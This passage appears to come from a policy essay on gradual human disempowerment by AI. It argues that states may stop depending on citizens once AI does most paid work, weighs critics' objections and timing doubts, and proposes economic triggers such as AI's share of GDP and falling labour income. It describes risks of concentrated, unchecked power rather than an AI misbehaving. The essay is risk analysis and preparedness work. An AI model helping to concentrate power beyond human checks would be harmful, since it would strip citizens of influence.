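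This is similar to a known problem in some countries with large oil revenues, where rulers can ignore citizens because they don't need their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues also make this comparison. But Norway has plenty of oil and remains a democracy, so losing economic importance doesn't have to mean losing political power.

Critics of the argument usually start by saying that if AI systems reliably do what their owners want, people can keep their shares and their votes, and ask their own AI to warn them when they are losing influence. Pensioners do little paid work, yet they have considerable political power in many countries. On this view, the real dangers are that a small group owns nearly all the AI or that AI doesn't obey its owners, and neither danger requires a new theory.

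The reply is that ownership and votes need a government to enforce them. A state that doesn't depend on its citizens could tax away their shares or ignore an election. Pensioners are also a special case, since they live among workers who expect to retire. But this reply shows only that people's rights would be less secure, not that they would lose them. Such a government may still respect rights because of its constitution, its officials' beliefs or fear of revolt.

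Other doubts concern timing. If takeoff is very fast, an AI-assisted catastrophe or coup may come before any gradual loss of influence. If it is slow, people may have decades to create new taxes, give citizens shares in AI companies or strengthen democratic institutions. Kapoor and colleagues think organisations change slowly, which gives some support to the slow scenario, although competition could still push every country in the same direction. The argument is also hard to test, because a fall in labour's share of income has many possible causes and may be reversible.

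Even so, an economic measure suits this danger better than a hacking test does. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of GDP, along with signs such as how many major corporate decisions AI makes. System A, the imaginary AI that can do 60% of paid work but nothing in the three fields, would deserve serious attention for this risk. Slow adoption is also less of a problem here, because workers lose most of their bargaining power only when employers replace them or can credibly threaten to.

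Wages are still an imperfect guide to influence. A dictator who can replace soldiers and police officers no longer needs their consent, even if everyone else keeps their job, and the American wage survey doesn't count soldiers. Similarly, Chan and colleagues warn that if automation leaves an AI company with far fewer human researchers, a handful of people might make dangerous decisions with few checks on them. The researchers who were replaced would have earned a tiny share of wages, but some of them might have refused to go along with those decisions.

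An economic threshold would therefore work best as one more trigger alongside those for AI research, biology and cyber offence. A government might, for example, review its tax system and its protections for voters once AI could do a third of paid work, and again once labour's share of income had fallen by a set amount. It could do this without declaring that AGI had arrived.

Companies would have trouble including such a trigger in their frameworks. Under OpenAI's criteria, a severe harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy. A gradual loss of influence is not immediate, and people who wanted to reverse it might have lost the power to do so before anyone could prove it was irreversible.
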